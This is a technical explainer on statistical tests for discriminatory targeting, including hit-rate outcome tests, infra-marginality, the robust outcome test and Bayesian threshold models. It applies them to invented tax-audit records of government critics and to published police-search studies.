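A few large cases can also dominate the average amount recovered per audit. If one of the 36 hits among critics brought in $900,000 and the other 35 shared the remaining $180,000, leaving out that one audit would reduce the average from $9,000 to about $1,500. The standard error formula for hit rates doesn't apply to this average. Researchers usually use the bootstrap instead, drawing thousands of new samples from the audit records to see how much the average varies, though even this can mislead when there is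 a single giant case. It makes sense to report both the hit rate and the average recovered, because if critics' audits find fewer violations and also recover less money, a preference for revenue can't explain the low hit rate.

### What to adjust for

The outcome test needs far fewer adjustments than a benchmark test, but it still needs some, because an authority can have good reasons for using different thresholds for different kinds of case. Audits of large companies take longer, so the authority may require more suspicion before opening one. It may require less in sectors whose records are quick to check. A budget cut raises the threshold for everyone that year. If critics mostly run small firms in sectors that are quick to audit, their hit rate will be lower even under an even-handed policy. The researcher should therefore compare them with non-critics whose firms are of similar size,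 in the same sector and audited in the same year.

*Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga 2009) makes this kind of adjustment for location, in case searches were easier or more frequent in some places. The hit rate in Maryland State Police searches from 1995 to 2006 was 9.8 points lower for Black drivers than for white drivers. Comparing drivers searched in the same neighbourhood reduced the gap to 7.7 points, so location accounted for about a fifth of it. Sanga warns that the adjustment could hide discrimination if police managers had ordered officers to search minority neighbourhoods more intensively than the results justified.

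This is included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres for the error of adjusting for a factor that itself carries the discrimination. Here is how it could arise in the invented records:

| Sector | Audits of non-critics | Audits of critics |
|---|---|---|
| Media and advocacy | 20, with 4 hits (20%) | 80, with 16 hits (20%) |
| All other sectors | 380, with 196 hits (52%) | 40, with 20 hits (50%) |
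| Total | 400, with 200 hits (50%) | 120, with 36 hits (30%) |

The gap in hit rates almost disappears within each sector. The authority appears to use a lower threshold for media and advocacy organisations, whatever their politics, and two thirds of its audits of critics are in that sector. If it uses the lower threshold because these audits take an afternoon, the adjusted figures are the right ones. If a minister chose the sector because it was full of critics, the adjusted figures hide the targeting, and the 20 non-critics were audited because they were in the same sector. The audit results are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher needs to know who made the sector a priority and when, and whether the authority treated other sectors with equally quick audits the same way.

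Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the historical example of redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods. An analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, because the lenders had discriminated by neighbourhood. They also measure the problem in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. The odds that police would frisk a Black or Hispanic person they had stopped were about 1.7 times the odds for a white person. Adjusting for everything the officers had recorded reduced the ratio to 1.2.

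Jung and colleagues instead use all the recorded information to predict each person's risk of carrying a weapon, then compare the frisk rates of people with similar predicted risk. The neighbourhood then counts only to the extent that it predicts weapons. In simulated stops with true ratios of 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, this method recovered the ratios almost exactly, while adjusting for all the recorded information nearly eliminated the disparity. In the real data, too, the method gave substantially larger disparities than the full adjustment. A researcher with case-level records could do the same for audits, but would have to assume that officials weren't acting on important information missing from the files. Jung and colleagues relax this assumption by calculating how much the results would change if officials had known more than the files record.

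Without such records, the best approach is to report the gap with and without each adjustment and explain why each factor is included. Size and year are usually safe to adjust for. Factors the authority creates, such as a risk score or a "priority case" label, are the most dangerous because they may already contain any bias.

### If people respond to the risk of an audit

The analysis so far assumes that each group's risk is fixed. Knowles and colleagues defend the use of average hit rates with a model in which people consider their chance of being caught when deciding whether to break the rules. The model draws on earlier economic work on tax auditing, so it is easy to restate in terms of audits.

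Suppose taxpayers of a certain type gain u by cheating if the authority doesn't audit them and lose j if it does. If the authority audits a share γ of them, their expected gain from cheating is (1 − γ)u − γj. This is zero when

γ = u / (u + j)

With a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $9,000, the break-even audit rate is 10%. Everyone of this type cheats below that rate, and nobody does above it. The authority audits a type whenever its risk exceeds the threshold t, which reflects the cost of an audit relative to the value of a hit. If the type's risk were above t, the authority would audit all of them, and they would stop cheating. If it were below t, the authority would audit none of them, and they would start again. The only stable outcome is a risk of exactly t, which the authority maintains by auditing just enough of them.

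Since the same is true of every type, everyone in a group ends up with a risk equal to the group's threshold. No cases far above the threshold distort the average, so the hit rate equals the threshold. In the invented records, the thresholds would be 50% for non-critics and 30% for critics. A group that gains more from cheating gets more audits but doesn't have a higher hit rate. If the gain rose from $1,000 to $3,000, the break-even audit rate would rise from 10% to 25%, but the authority would still find violations in a share t of its audits. Knowles and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they interpreted the Maryland searches.

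The model also predicts equal hit rates across any other characteristic that police can see, provided they have no preference about whom to search. Knowles and colleagues checked this for sex and found drugs in 32% of searches of men and 36% of searches of women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Generalising the Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Law Enforcement* (Persico and Todd, 2006) extended the model and applied it to vehicle searches in Wichita, Kansas. The results were again consistent with police trying to maximise successful searches.

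The Maryland result has held up less well. A court settlement had required the state police to record all vehicle searches, but Knowles and colleagues used only those on Interstate 95, the road at the centre of the lawsuit. Sanga reproduced their finding for that road and then added searches from the rest of the state. Across all 5,306 searches in the same years, 1995 to 1999, the hit rate was 35% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. The 6-point gap between white and Black drivers is more than four times its standard error. Sanga suggests that police may have changed their behaviour on the road that the lawsuit was about. A tax authority under investigation for its treatment of one well-known group of critics might likewise change how it audits that group, so researchers should also look at audits that nobody has complained about.

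The hit rates also differed by road, which is awkward for the model. Over the longer period to 2006, searches of white drivers succeeded 28% of the time on Interstate 95 and 41% of the time elsewhere. Police who only wanted to maximise successful searches, at the same cost everywhere, would have moved their efforts to the other roads until the rates met. (They may have valued finds on the interstate more, if these tended to be larger.)

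*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches: Additional Theory and Evidence*, by Dharmapala and Ross, changes the model to allow for the fact that police often never encounter a potential offender and that offences vary in seriousness. With these changes, the original Maryland data are consistent with prejudice against Black drivers, no prejudice, or prejudice in the other direction. The first change matters because an offender who is unlikely to meet the police may carry drugs even if police search every such driver they meet. That person's probability of carrying drugs stays above the threshold for a search, and the problem of infra-marginality returns.

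As Simoiu and colleagues summarise it, the criminologists Engel and Tillyer objected in 2008 that the model needs drivers and officers to be rational, and every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. In *Critique of the "Outcome Test" in Racial Profiling Research* (Engel, 2008), Engel argued more broadly that police data make it virtually impossible to tell why an officer searched someone, whether or not the search succeeded, so low hit rates for a minority can reveal a disparity but not racial profiling. Persico and Todd defended the test in the same journal issue, arguing in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches* (2008) that biased searches are most likely to come to light through disproportionately low hit rates. Engel's point about motives seems right, but it applies to every statistical test of this kind. The objection about what drivers know is more damaging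 to the model, because without that knowledge nothing would make risk settle at the threshold.

### Can taxpayers and charities know their audit risk?

Taxpayers have some information about their chances of an audit, because the IRS publishes audit rates by income and professional advisers see many clients' audits. A large company that faces an audit most years has a good idea of its chances, so the model may describe such a company fairly well.

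The model requires taxpayers to know the audit rate for people who look like them to the tax authority, which may have bank reports and tips they have never heard of. Most taxpayers know far less than that. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers can't manipulate their risk of audit, and Elzayn and colleagues, who saw some of the details, could not publish them. Public audit rates also go out of date quickly. According to Black and colleagues, the rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

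The numbers don't fit a simple version of the model either. Elzayn and colleagues put the overall audit rate for US individual taxpayers at 0.54%. At that rate, a taxpayer who cared only about the expected gain would cheat unless getting caught cost 184 times as much as cheating saved, and ordinary tax penalties are far smaller. Many people comply because their employers and banks report their income, because they are cautious or because they think they should. Others break the rules by mistake, and a higher audit rate does little to deter them.

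There is also direct evidence that tax risk does not settle at a single level. In the random audits that Black and colleagues studied, the share of people underreporting by more than $200 rose steadily with income. Differences in audit costs could explain some of this, since cheap postal audits would justify a lower threshold for people with low incomes. But if everyone's risk were at the threshold, the IRS could choose its audits by lottery within each cost level and find just as many violations without the prediction models it has relied on since the 1970s.

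Canadian charities had even less information during the political-activity audits. The programme was new, its rules were vague, and the published totals gave very different audit rates depending on which pool was used. News of audits of the government's critics may have led other charities to overestimate the risk of an audit. A charity that gives up all political work out of fear has almost no risk of breaking the political rules, however low the agency sets its threshold. A charity that misunderstands the rules may be far above the threshold without knowing it. Average hit rates for groups like these are probably above their thresholds, by an amount that depends on how risk is spread within each group.

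## Checking whether different risk distributions explain the gap

In the first worked example, critics and non-critics had the same risks, and the model of Knowles and colleagues assumes that everyone's risk settles at the threshold. Either assumption avoids the problem of infra-marginality. If neither holds, hit rates can differ when thresholds are equal, and they can also fail to reveal a real difference in thresholds.

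Simoiu and colleagues see some awareness of the problem in the 1993 mortgage debate and credit Ayres with the first detailed discussion, in 2002. Ayres considered the success rate of police searches strong evidence of the average level of suspicion behind them, but warned that a lower average for minority drivers doesn't necessarily mean police search them at a lower threshold of suspicion.

In an example from Simoiu and colleagues, police can easily tell apart two types of white driver, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75% chance. They can also tell apart two types of Black driver, one with a 1% chance and the other with a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance, 75% of their searches of white drivers will succeed but only 50% of their searches of Black drivers will. The outcome test would suggest bias against Black drivers, although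 the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

### The same records without a double standard

In the invented records, the authority audited 400 of 10,000 non-critics with a 50% hit rate, and 120 of 1,000 critics with a 30% hit rate. Here are two accounts of what lay behind those figures:

| | Double standard: non-critics | Double standard: critics | One threshold: non-critics | One threshold: critics |
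|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members at 50% risk | 400 | 40 | 400 | 0 |
| Members at 30% risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Members at 20% risk | 800 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Members at 5% risk | 8,800 | 880 | 9,600 | 880 |
| Suspicion threshold | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Audits | 400 | 120 | 400 | 120 |
| Expected hits | 200 | 36 | 200 | 36 |

In the double-standard account, the two groups have the same mix of risks, but the authority audits critics down to a lower level of risk. In the one-threshold account, 4% of non-critics have a 50% risk, 12% of critics have a 30% risk and everyone else has a 5% risk. Any common threshold above 5% and up to 30% would produce the observed audits and hits. The suspicious non-critics might be traders whose suppliers' invoices contradict their tax returns, while the suspicious critics might be campaign groups with muddled accounts, which look bad but often turn out to be in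 order.

An outsider sees only the bottom two rows of the table and the size of each group, and these are the same in both accounts. Collecting more records therefore wouldn't help show which account is right. With ten times as many audits, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would shrink to about a third of its current size, and a researcher who trusted the outcome test would become more confident of a double standard that might not exist.

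### A double standard with a higher hit rate

Infra-marginality can also hide a double standard. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 critics have an 80% risk and 50 have a 20% risk. Among the 10,000 non-critics, 500 have a 50% risk and 500 have a 20% risk. Everyone else has a risk near zero. The authority audits critics whose risk is at least 15%, but audits non-critics only if their risk is at least 40%.

The authority audits 150 critics and can expect 90 hits, a hit rate of 60%. It audits 500 non-critics and can expect 250 hits, a hit rate of 50%. By the outcome test, the authority seems harder on non-critics, even though it audits 50 critics with a 20% risk and leaves 500 non-critics with the same risk unaudited.

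If the authority had applied the 40% threshold to everyone, the critics' hit rate would have been 80%. The extra audits lowered it to 60%, which was still above the non-critics' rate. In the IRS's review of Tea Party applications, those with listed names also had a higher hit rate, even though a name alone was enough to trigger a review.

### Do critics break the rules more often?

Both examples depend on critics and non-critics having different risks. The best evidence that political opposition changes tax behaviour comes from the county study mentioned earlier. Cullen and colleagues studied 1,907 US counties that favoured the same party in every presidential election from 1996 to 2008. They compared tax data from before and after the two elections in which the presidency changed hands (1999 with 2001, and 2007 with 2009). They measured a county's "alignment" as the average share of its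 two-party vote that went to the current president's party. A county that usually gives Democrats 80% of its vote would go from 20% to 80% aligned when a Democrat replaces a Republican. The average county's alignment changed by about 30 percentage points.

The study compares changes within counties in the same state, so lasting differences between Democratic and Republican areas do not affect the result. The deep recession that coincided with the 2008 election is a bigger concern. The researchers adjusted for wages, pensions, interest and unemployment benefits, using the forms that employers, banks and others send to the IRS.

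When an average county moved into alignment, its residents reported 2.6% more income from small businesses, partnerships and rents, or about $50 per person. This is the income that taxpayers can most easily hide. Reported wages, which employers also report, did not change. EITC claims fell by 2.3% among self-employed people whose earnings were suspiciously close to the minimum needed for the maximum credit. Per resident, audits fell by nearly 4%, and audits that found additional tax owed fell by about 2%.

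Audits could also have fallen because the administration went easy on its own supporters' counties. Cullen and colleagues treat audits as a sign of evasion because computers select most of the returns to be audited. The income and credit figures are stronger evidence, because they come from the tax returns themselves and biased auditing can't easily explain them.

The study does not report hit rates, but its two audit figures imply a small drop. When a county fell out of alignment, audits rose by a larger percentage than successful audits, so the share of audits that found tax owed must have fallen, by a little under 2% in relative terms. A lower threshold for the president's opponents would produce this combination of more audits and a lower hit rate. But the difference is small enough that it may well be chance, and extra evasion could also produce the same pattern under an unchanged threshold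 if most of the new cases were only moderately suspicious.

The effects on business income and audits come mainly from the 2008 election, and those on the EITC mainly from the 2000 election. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that county data can't show whether the people whose alignment changed were the ones who changed their tax returns. Their agreement with the IRS did not allow them to estimate separate effects for Democratic and Republican counties.

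The effects are also small. In an interview for the Research Highlights Podcast's *The politics of tax evasion* (2021), Cullen put them at 2 to 4%. Even if a county went from unanimous opposition to unanimous support, the estimates would imply only about 12% fewer audits. The authority in the invented records audited critics at three times the rate of non-critics. If critics differ from other taxpayers only as much as opposition voters differ from government supporters, a difference in evasion can't explain a gap that large. But active critics may differ much more. *Why Pay Our Fair Share?*, which uses World Bank surveys of firms, argues that firms are less willing to comply when they believe that influence over the government works against them, and finds more evasion in line with this. A business owner whom the government has shut out of public contracts might feel more aggrieved than someone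 who only voted for the losing side.

Critics may instead be more careful taxpayers than others, since someone who has attacked the finance minister on television has good reason to expect an audit and keep receipts. *Tax Monitoring as a Political Cost* describes the theory that politically prominent firms limit aggressive tax behaviour because they expect scrutiny, and cites a 2013 study by Mills, Nutter and Schwab that found less tax avoidance among such firms. Prominent firms aren't necessarily critics (many are government contractors), but the reasoning applies at least as well to firms that expect a hostile audit.

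Fear of an audit can have this effect even when it is unrealistic. The UCLA Anderson Review reports on a large field experiment in which threats of an audit deterred evasion, even though companies did not respond to information about audits as rational calculation would predict. In a 2016 survey that Cullen and colleagues analysed, American respondents guessed on average that the IRS audits 23% of taxpayers a year, when the true figure was about 0.5%.

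The same survey found no clear difference between Democrats' and Republicans' guesses. Cullen and colleagues looked at polls from 2002 and 2003, under a Republican president, and found only one weak sign that Democrats worried more. It appeared when the researchers included people who merely leaned towards a party. Voting for the opposition doesn't seem to make people expect an audit. A newspaper owner who has seen three other owners audited has more reason to expect one, but nobody seems to have measured how such people respond.

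A researcher can't assume that critics as a group are riskier or safer than everyone else. Some may well evade tax in protest while others become scrupulous. The critics' average risk could then be the same as the non-critics', but with more critics at the extremes.

### Are critics harder to judge?

The spread of risk within a group also depends on what the authority knows. If it knew nothing about individual members, they would all have the same risk, equal to the group's overall violation rate. If it knew everything, every risk would be 0% or 100%, and every audit would find a violation. Between these extremes, better information generally spreads the risks out. An authority that knows more about non-critics can therefore have a higher hit rate among them, even if critics break the rules equally often and face the same threshold.

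Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary groups of drivers, red and blue. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the red searches and 44% of the blue ones. These figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. They fit equally well if the blue threshold is 25% and the blue drivers' risks are more spread out. In that case blue drivers face the lower threshold, even though police search them less often and with more success.

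They consider this situation "quite ordinary" and suggest two ways it could arise. Innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment might be as nervous as guilty ones, so officers can't tell them apart. Or one group may have more practice at hiding its crimes. Critics could be hard to judge for similar reasons. A campaign group that conceals its donors' names to protect them from reprisals can look much like one that is laundering money. But prominent critics have enemies who send in tips and reporters who dig through their accounts, so the authority may know an unusual amount about them.

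A related difficulty, which Ayres calls subgroup validity, is that a warning sign may be informative for one group but not for another. Large transfers from abroad might be a good sign of tax evasion among ordinary firms but a poor one among human rights groups, which often have foreign donors. An authority that audits everyone with such transfers will have a low hit rate among human rights groups because it ignores the type of organization. Gaebler and Goel measure thresholds against true risk, so they would count this as a lower threshold for human rights groups, though the authority may not have intended it.

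### The robust outcome test

Ayres concluded that outcome tests are most credible when combined with more traditional evidence of unjustified disparities. Gaebler and Goel proved a theorem that justifies one such combination. Applied to audits, their robust outcome test indicates a lower threshold for critics if the authority audits critics more often than non-critics and has a lower hit rate among them. It indicates a lower threshold for non-critics if both differences are reversed. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

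The theorem assumes the standard model, with a threshold of t_C for critics and t_N for non-critics. It also assumes that Pr(critic | R = r), the share of critics among people with risk r, only rises or only falls as r increases. Under these assumptions:

if audit rate of critics > audit rate of non-critics > 0

and hit rate of critics < hit rate of non-critics,

then t_C < t_N.

The assumption about the share of critics is the monotone likelihood ratio condition. The likelihood ratio at risk r is the height of the critics' risk curve at r divided by the height of the non-critics' curve. Multiplying this ratio by the number of critics per non-critic in the audit pool gives the odds that someone with risk r is a critic. Because that number is the same at every r, the likelihood ratio rises with risk exactly when the share of critics does.

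Gaebler and Goel give a short proof in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. The proof uses two consequences of the condition. First, the group with the higher base rate (the overall rate of violations) also has the larger share of members above any given level of risk. Second, its members above that level have a higher average risk than the other group's.

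Suppose critics do not face a lower threshold than non-critics. If critics have the lower base rate, a smaller share of them is above the non-critics' threshold, and a higher threshold for critics would reduce that share further, so the authority can't be auditing them more often. If critics have the higher base rate, those above the non-critics' threshold have a higher average risk than the non-critics above it, and a higher threshold for critics would raise that average further, so their hit rate can't be lower. Therefore, if the authority audits critics more often and their hit rate is lower, their threshold must be lower. The researcher can conclude this without knowing which group has the higher base rate.

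A more general version of the theorem allows the chance of an audit to rise gradually with risk, which is useful because few audit offices apply an exact cut-off. It requires officials to be about equally sensitive to risk in both groups. An office that ranks ordinary taxpayers carefully but picks critics from a minister's list without looking at their files would not meet this requirement. The general version also covers amounts of money, so a researcher can compare average recoveries instead of hit rates if the authority's aim is revenue.

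### How often the condition holds

Two normal (bell-shaped) distributions satisfy the condition only if they have the same spread. Two beta distributions, which statisticians often use to model probabilities, satisfy it if their curves cross exactly once. Gaebler and Goel expect the condition to hold roughly when accurate decisions are about equally hard to make for members of each group. The red and blue drivers violate it when the blue drivers' risks are much more spread out, and the robust test then points to the wrong group.

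Gaebler and Goel give a similar example. A lender approves every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and so approves 50% of applicants in one group and 38% in another. Borrowers in the second group repay more often (67% against 62%) because the lender can more easily tell who in that group will repay. The outcome test would wrongly indicate that the lender held the second group to a higher standard.

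To see how common such cases are, Gaebler and Goel looked at loans from an online lender, bail decisions in Florida, searches of pedestrians in New York, and law school admissions. They estimated each person's risk from the available records, sorted people into ten risk bands, and checked how the share of Black or Hispanic people changed from band to band. In every comparison the share rose or fell fairly steadily, with some modest exceptions.

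They then tested whether those exceptions mattered. They used the estimated risks to simulate decisions with many combinations of thresholds for Black and white people. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When the thresholds differed, it often detected the difference, nearly always in the right direction. The ordinary outcome test frequently found discrimination where there was none, or against the group that the simulated officials favoured. The results were similar when the chance of a decision rose gradually with risk.

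This is good evidence for the four domains, but none of them involves taxes or politics. The risk estimates also use only recorded information, and the researchers could observe repayment, for example, only among people who had received loans. The equivalent audit data would not include a tip from a former employee or a minister's phone call, and such information may differ between critics and others. A researcher with case files could still repeat the check for audits and see whether the share of critics changes steadily with estimated risk.

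A clear failure of the condition might itself be a warning sign. Gaebler and Goel point out that it could mean officials are ignoring important information to disguise discrimination, as lenders did in redlining. An audit office could do something similar by never checking the documents that would clear innocent critics. The critics' risks would then stay bunched together, and the office could audit many of them while formally applying one threshold to everyone.

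### Searches by 56 Californian police agencies

Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops that 56 Californian agencies made in 2022. For each agency, they compared racial groups by how often officers searched the people they had stopped and how often those searches found contraband. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people, and a smaller share of those searches found contraband. In 32, the same was true of Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive.

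By the ordinary outcome test, about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. Gaebler and Goel find this hard to believe, given the extensive research on police discrimination. They argue that such results also undermine the ordinary test's findings of discrimination against minorities. The robust test avoids these results because officers in those agencies mostly did not search white people more often than Black people.

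That is a fair criticism of the ordinary test, but it doesn't show that the robust test is right about the 33 agencies. The researchers could not check the condition in the Californian data, because officers record many details only when they carry out a search. They rely instead on their results for New York, where police stopped pedestrians, whereas most of the Californian stops were of vehicles. The findings seem likely to be right for most agencies, mainly because they agree with research using other methods. Much less research of that kind exists for political audits.

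The study tested decisions to search people, not decisions to stop them, partly to avoid the denominator problem. Researchers studying audits can't always avoid it. The ordinary outcome test needs only the audits and their results, but the robust test also needs audit rates, which depend on who is counted in the audit pool. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 non-critics in the invented records have only wage income, which their employers report, and that the authority has never audited anyone like them. If the researcher leaves them out, the audit rate for the other non-critics is 20%, well above the critics' 12%, and the robust test becomes inconclusive.

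The theorem applies to raw audit and hit rates, not to audit rates adjusted in a regression. A researcher can run the test separately for small and large firms, but the condition then has to hold within each size class. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of whether conferences hold some groups' papers to a higher standard, compares acceptance rates for papers with equal review scores, which is one reason it describes its design only as "inspired by" the robust test.

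### The two examples under the robust test

In the invented records, the authority audits critics more often (12% against 4%) and those audits succeed less often (30% against 50%), so the robust test indicates a lower threshold for critics. To allow for chance, Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each difference separately and using the larger of the two p-values, which is about 0.00002 here.

The finding is correct if the double-standard account is true, because critics are one in eleven of the people at every level of risk, which satisfies the condition. Under the one-threshold account, the finding is wrong. Critics make up 8% of the people with a 5% risk, all of those with a 30% risk and none of those with a 50% risk. Their share rises and then falls, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Both accounts produce the same records, so we can't tell from the records whether the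 test's finding is correct.

A researcher has to judge which account is more plausible. The one-threshold account assumes an extreme risk distribution, with no critics at all among the most suspicious cases. But the example of the red and blue drivers shows that the test can also mislead when the distributions are smooth and ordinary. It is probably most useful to ask whether the authority had much better information about non-critics than about critics. If it relied on the same kinds of tax returns and bank reports for both groups, the double standard is the better explanation.

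In the example with many high-risk critics, the authority audits critics more often (15% against 5%) but also with more success (60% against 50%), so the robust test is inconclusive. It avoids the ordinary outcome test's mistake of finding a lower threshold for the wrong group, but it still doesn't detect the double standard. The condition fails here too, because everyone at 80% risk is a critic and no one at 50% risk is, but the test can be inconclusive even when the condition holds.

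### When base rates are far apart

The following table shows three possible groups of 1,000 critics and one group of 1,000 non-critics. The authority audits non-critics whose risk is at least 40% and critics whose risk is at least 15%. All three groups of critics satisfy the condition when compared with the non-critics.

| | Non-critics | Critics with similar risks | Critics with much higher risks | Careful critics |
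|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members at 80% risk | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Members at 50% risk | 40 | 50 | 50 | 4 |
| Members at 20% risk | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Members near zero risk | 900 | 880 | 800 | 966 |
| Audits | 50 | 120 | 200 | 34 |
| Expected hits | 28 | 51 | 115 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 56% | 43% | 58% | 24% |
| Robust outcome test | – | Lower threshold for critics | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

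The double standard is equally large in each case, but the test detects it only when the two groups have similar risks. When critics have much higher risks, the 100 critics with an 80% risk keep the hit rate up despite the 50 weak cases. The authority would have to go considerably further for the test to detect the double standard. If it also audited 50 critics with a risk near zero, the hit rate for critics would fall to 46%, and the test would show a lower threshold for them.

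So few careful critics look suspicious that the authority audits them less often than non-critics, even though it applies a lower threshold to them. The ordinary outcome test would get this case right, because the hit rate is 24% for critics and 56% for non-critics. But a researcher who didn't know that critics were unusually careful couldn't tell whether to trust the hit rates or the audit rates.

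Gaebler and Goel found the same tendency in a large set of simulations with beta distributions. They varied the base rates and tried every combination of thresholds from 1% to 99%. The further apart the base rates were, the more often the test was inconclusive. Among their four real domains, law school admissions had an especially large gap in base rates, and many of the simulated double standards there went undetected.

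An inconclusive result therefore doesn't show that an authority holds critics and other people to the same standard, particularly if there is reason to think that critics break the rules much more or much less often. A positive result doesn't measure the size of the double standard. Gaebler and Goel suspect that larger gaps in the two rates point to more discrimination, but they have not proved it. Estimating each group's threshold requires stronger assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, which the threshold test makes.

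## Estimating suspicion thresholds with a Bayesian model

The threshold test estimates a suspicion threshold for every group. The researcher chooses a mathematical form for the risk distributions, and a computer looks for combinations of risk distributions and thresholds that could have produced the observed audit rates and hit rates. Simoiu and colleagues designed the test for police searches of cars, but it needs little change to work for a tax authority with several regional offices.

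### From risk to recorded audits

Suppose the authority has D regional offices and a researcher has sorted taxpayers into G groups. The model assumes the following steps for each taxpayer in an office's audit pool:

1. The office looks at the information it has, which implies a risk R. The model treats R as a random draw from the risk distribution of the taxpayer's group at that office.
2. The office audits the taxpayer if R is at least t, its threshold for that group.
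3. The audit finds a violation with probability R.

The researcher doesn't observe R and doesn't need the tips and bank reports behind it. Anything that makes one taxpayer look more suspicious than another adds to the spread of the risk distribution, so missing information doesn't distort the result as it can in a benchmark test.

Simoiu and colleagues model risk with beta distributions, whose shape is determined by two numbers. The mean, φ, is the share of the group that has broken the rules. The concentration, λ, measures how tightly the members' risks bunch around that mean. With a mean of 10%, the standard deviation is 12 percentage points if λ is 5, but only 4 points if λ is 50.

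Write I_t(φ, λ) for the share of the distribution that lies below t. Then

audit rate = 1 − I_t(φ, λ)

hit rate = φ × [1 − I_t(μ, λ + 1)] / [1 − I_t(φ, λ)], where μ = (φλ + 1) / (λ + 1)

These are the audit rate and hit rate of the standard model, worked out for a beta distribution. Normally a computer has to evaluate them, but they become simple when φ = 1/λ:

audit rate = (1 − t)^(λ − 1)

hit rate = t + (1 − t)/λ

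In the invented records, the authority audited 120 of 1,000 critics and had 36 hits. Suppose the critics' risks have a concentration of 9.6, and so a mean of 10.4%, and the threshold is 22%. The expected audit rate is 0.78^8.6, or about 12%, and the expected hit rate is 0.22 + 0.78/9.6, or about 30%. Both match the records. If the threshold were 30% and the distribution stayed the same, we would expect about 47 audits and a hit rate of 37%, which match the records poorly.

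A different risk distribution could make the 30% hit rate fit another threshold, however. Each group at each office has three unknowns (φ, λ and t), and the records supply only two rates. Simoiu and colleagues therefore restrict how the distributions can vary:

φ_gd = logit⁻¹(φ_g + φ_d)

λ_gd = exp(λ_g + λ_d)

Here g is the group and d is the office. The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and logit⁻¹ converts log-odds back into a probability. The terms φ_g and λ_g vary only by group, and φ_d and λ_d vary only by office. The largest office is the reference point, so its φ_d and λ_d are zero.

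Suppose 5% of non-critics and 10% of critics at the largest office have broken the rules. The critics' odds of a violation are then 2.1 times the non-critics' odds, and the model applies that ratio at every office. If 10% of non-critics at another office have broken the rules, the share of critics there who have done so must be 19%. This restriction doesn't apply to the thresholds, which can differ for each group at each office.

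### Priors and sampling

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the unknowns is before the researcher looks at the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns. Combining the prior and the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data.

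The model's likelihood treats the number of audits of each group at each office as a binomial draw from the audit pool, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses where the chance of heads is the audit rate. The number of hits is a second binomial draw, from the audits. The researcher therefore needs only the size of the audit pool, the number of audits and the number of hits for each group at each office. An authority could release these counts without disclosing individual files, although very small counts might identify people.

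For the group terms φ_g and λ_g, Simoiu and colleagues use normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Two standard deviations either side of zero correspond to violation rates from 2% to 98%, so this prior rules out very little. The thresholds have a hierarchical prior:

logit(t_gd) ~ Normal(m_g, s_g)

The thresholds have a hierarchical prior, so a group's thresholds at the various offices come from a common distribution, whose mean m_g and standard deviation s_g the model also estimates. If an office has audited only six critics, its records contain little information about its threshold for them, so the model pulls the estimate towards the average for critics at other offices. With 600 audits of critics, the estimate stays close to what the office's own data would give. The office terms φ_d and λ_d have hierarchical priors of the same kind.

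The model has hundreds of unknowns, so the posterior has no simple formula. Simoiu and colleagues instead drew samples from it by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that moves through the possible values and spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. They ran five separate chains, discarded the first 2,500 steps of each and checked that the chains had settled on the same distribution.

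Each sample contains a full set of thresholds and risk distributions. The estimate of the critics' threshold is its average over all the samples, and the middle 95% of the sampled values form a 95% credible interval. If the model and priors are right, the threshold has a 95% probability of lying in that interval. A researcher can also compute the gap between critics and non-critics in each sample. If the critics' threshold is lower in 97% of samples, the posterior probability that critics face a lower threshold is 97%. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that real risks don't follow a beta distribution.

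### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues obtained records of 9.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014. They left out the state patrol, which made 47% of the stops but only 12% of the searches, and used the 100 largest local departments. That left 4.5 million stops. Officers searched 4.1% of the drivers and found contraband, such as drugs or weapons, in 29% of the searches.

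| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

The thresholds are averages over the departments, weighted by number of stops. They are far below the hit rates because many searched drivers were much more suspicious than the threshold required. According to the threshold test, officers searched Black drivers on about half the suspicion they required for white drivers, whereas the difference of only 3 points between the two groups' hit rates would suggest a slight double standard at most.

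The tests disagree in another way for Asian drivers. The hit rate for Asian drivers was 6 percentage points lower than for white drivers, so the outcome test suggests that police searched them on weaker grounds. But police also searched Asian drivers less often, and the credible intervals for the two groups' estimated thresholds overlap.

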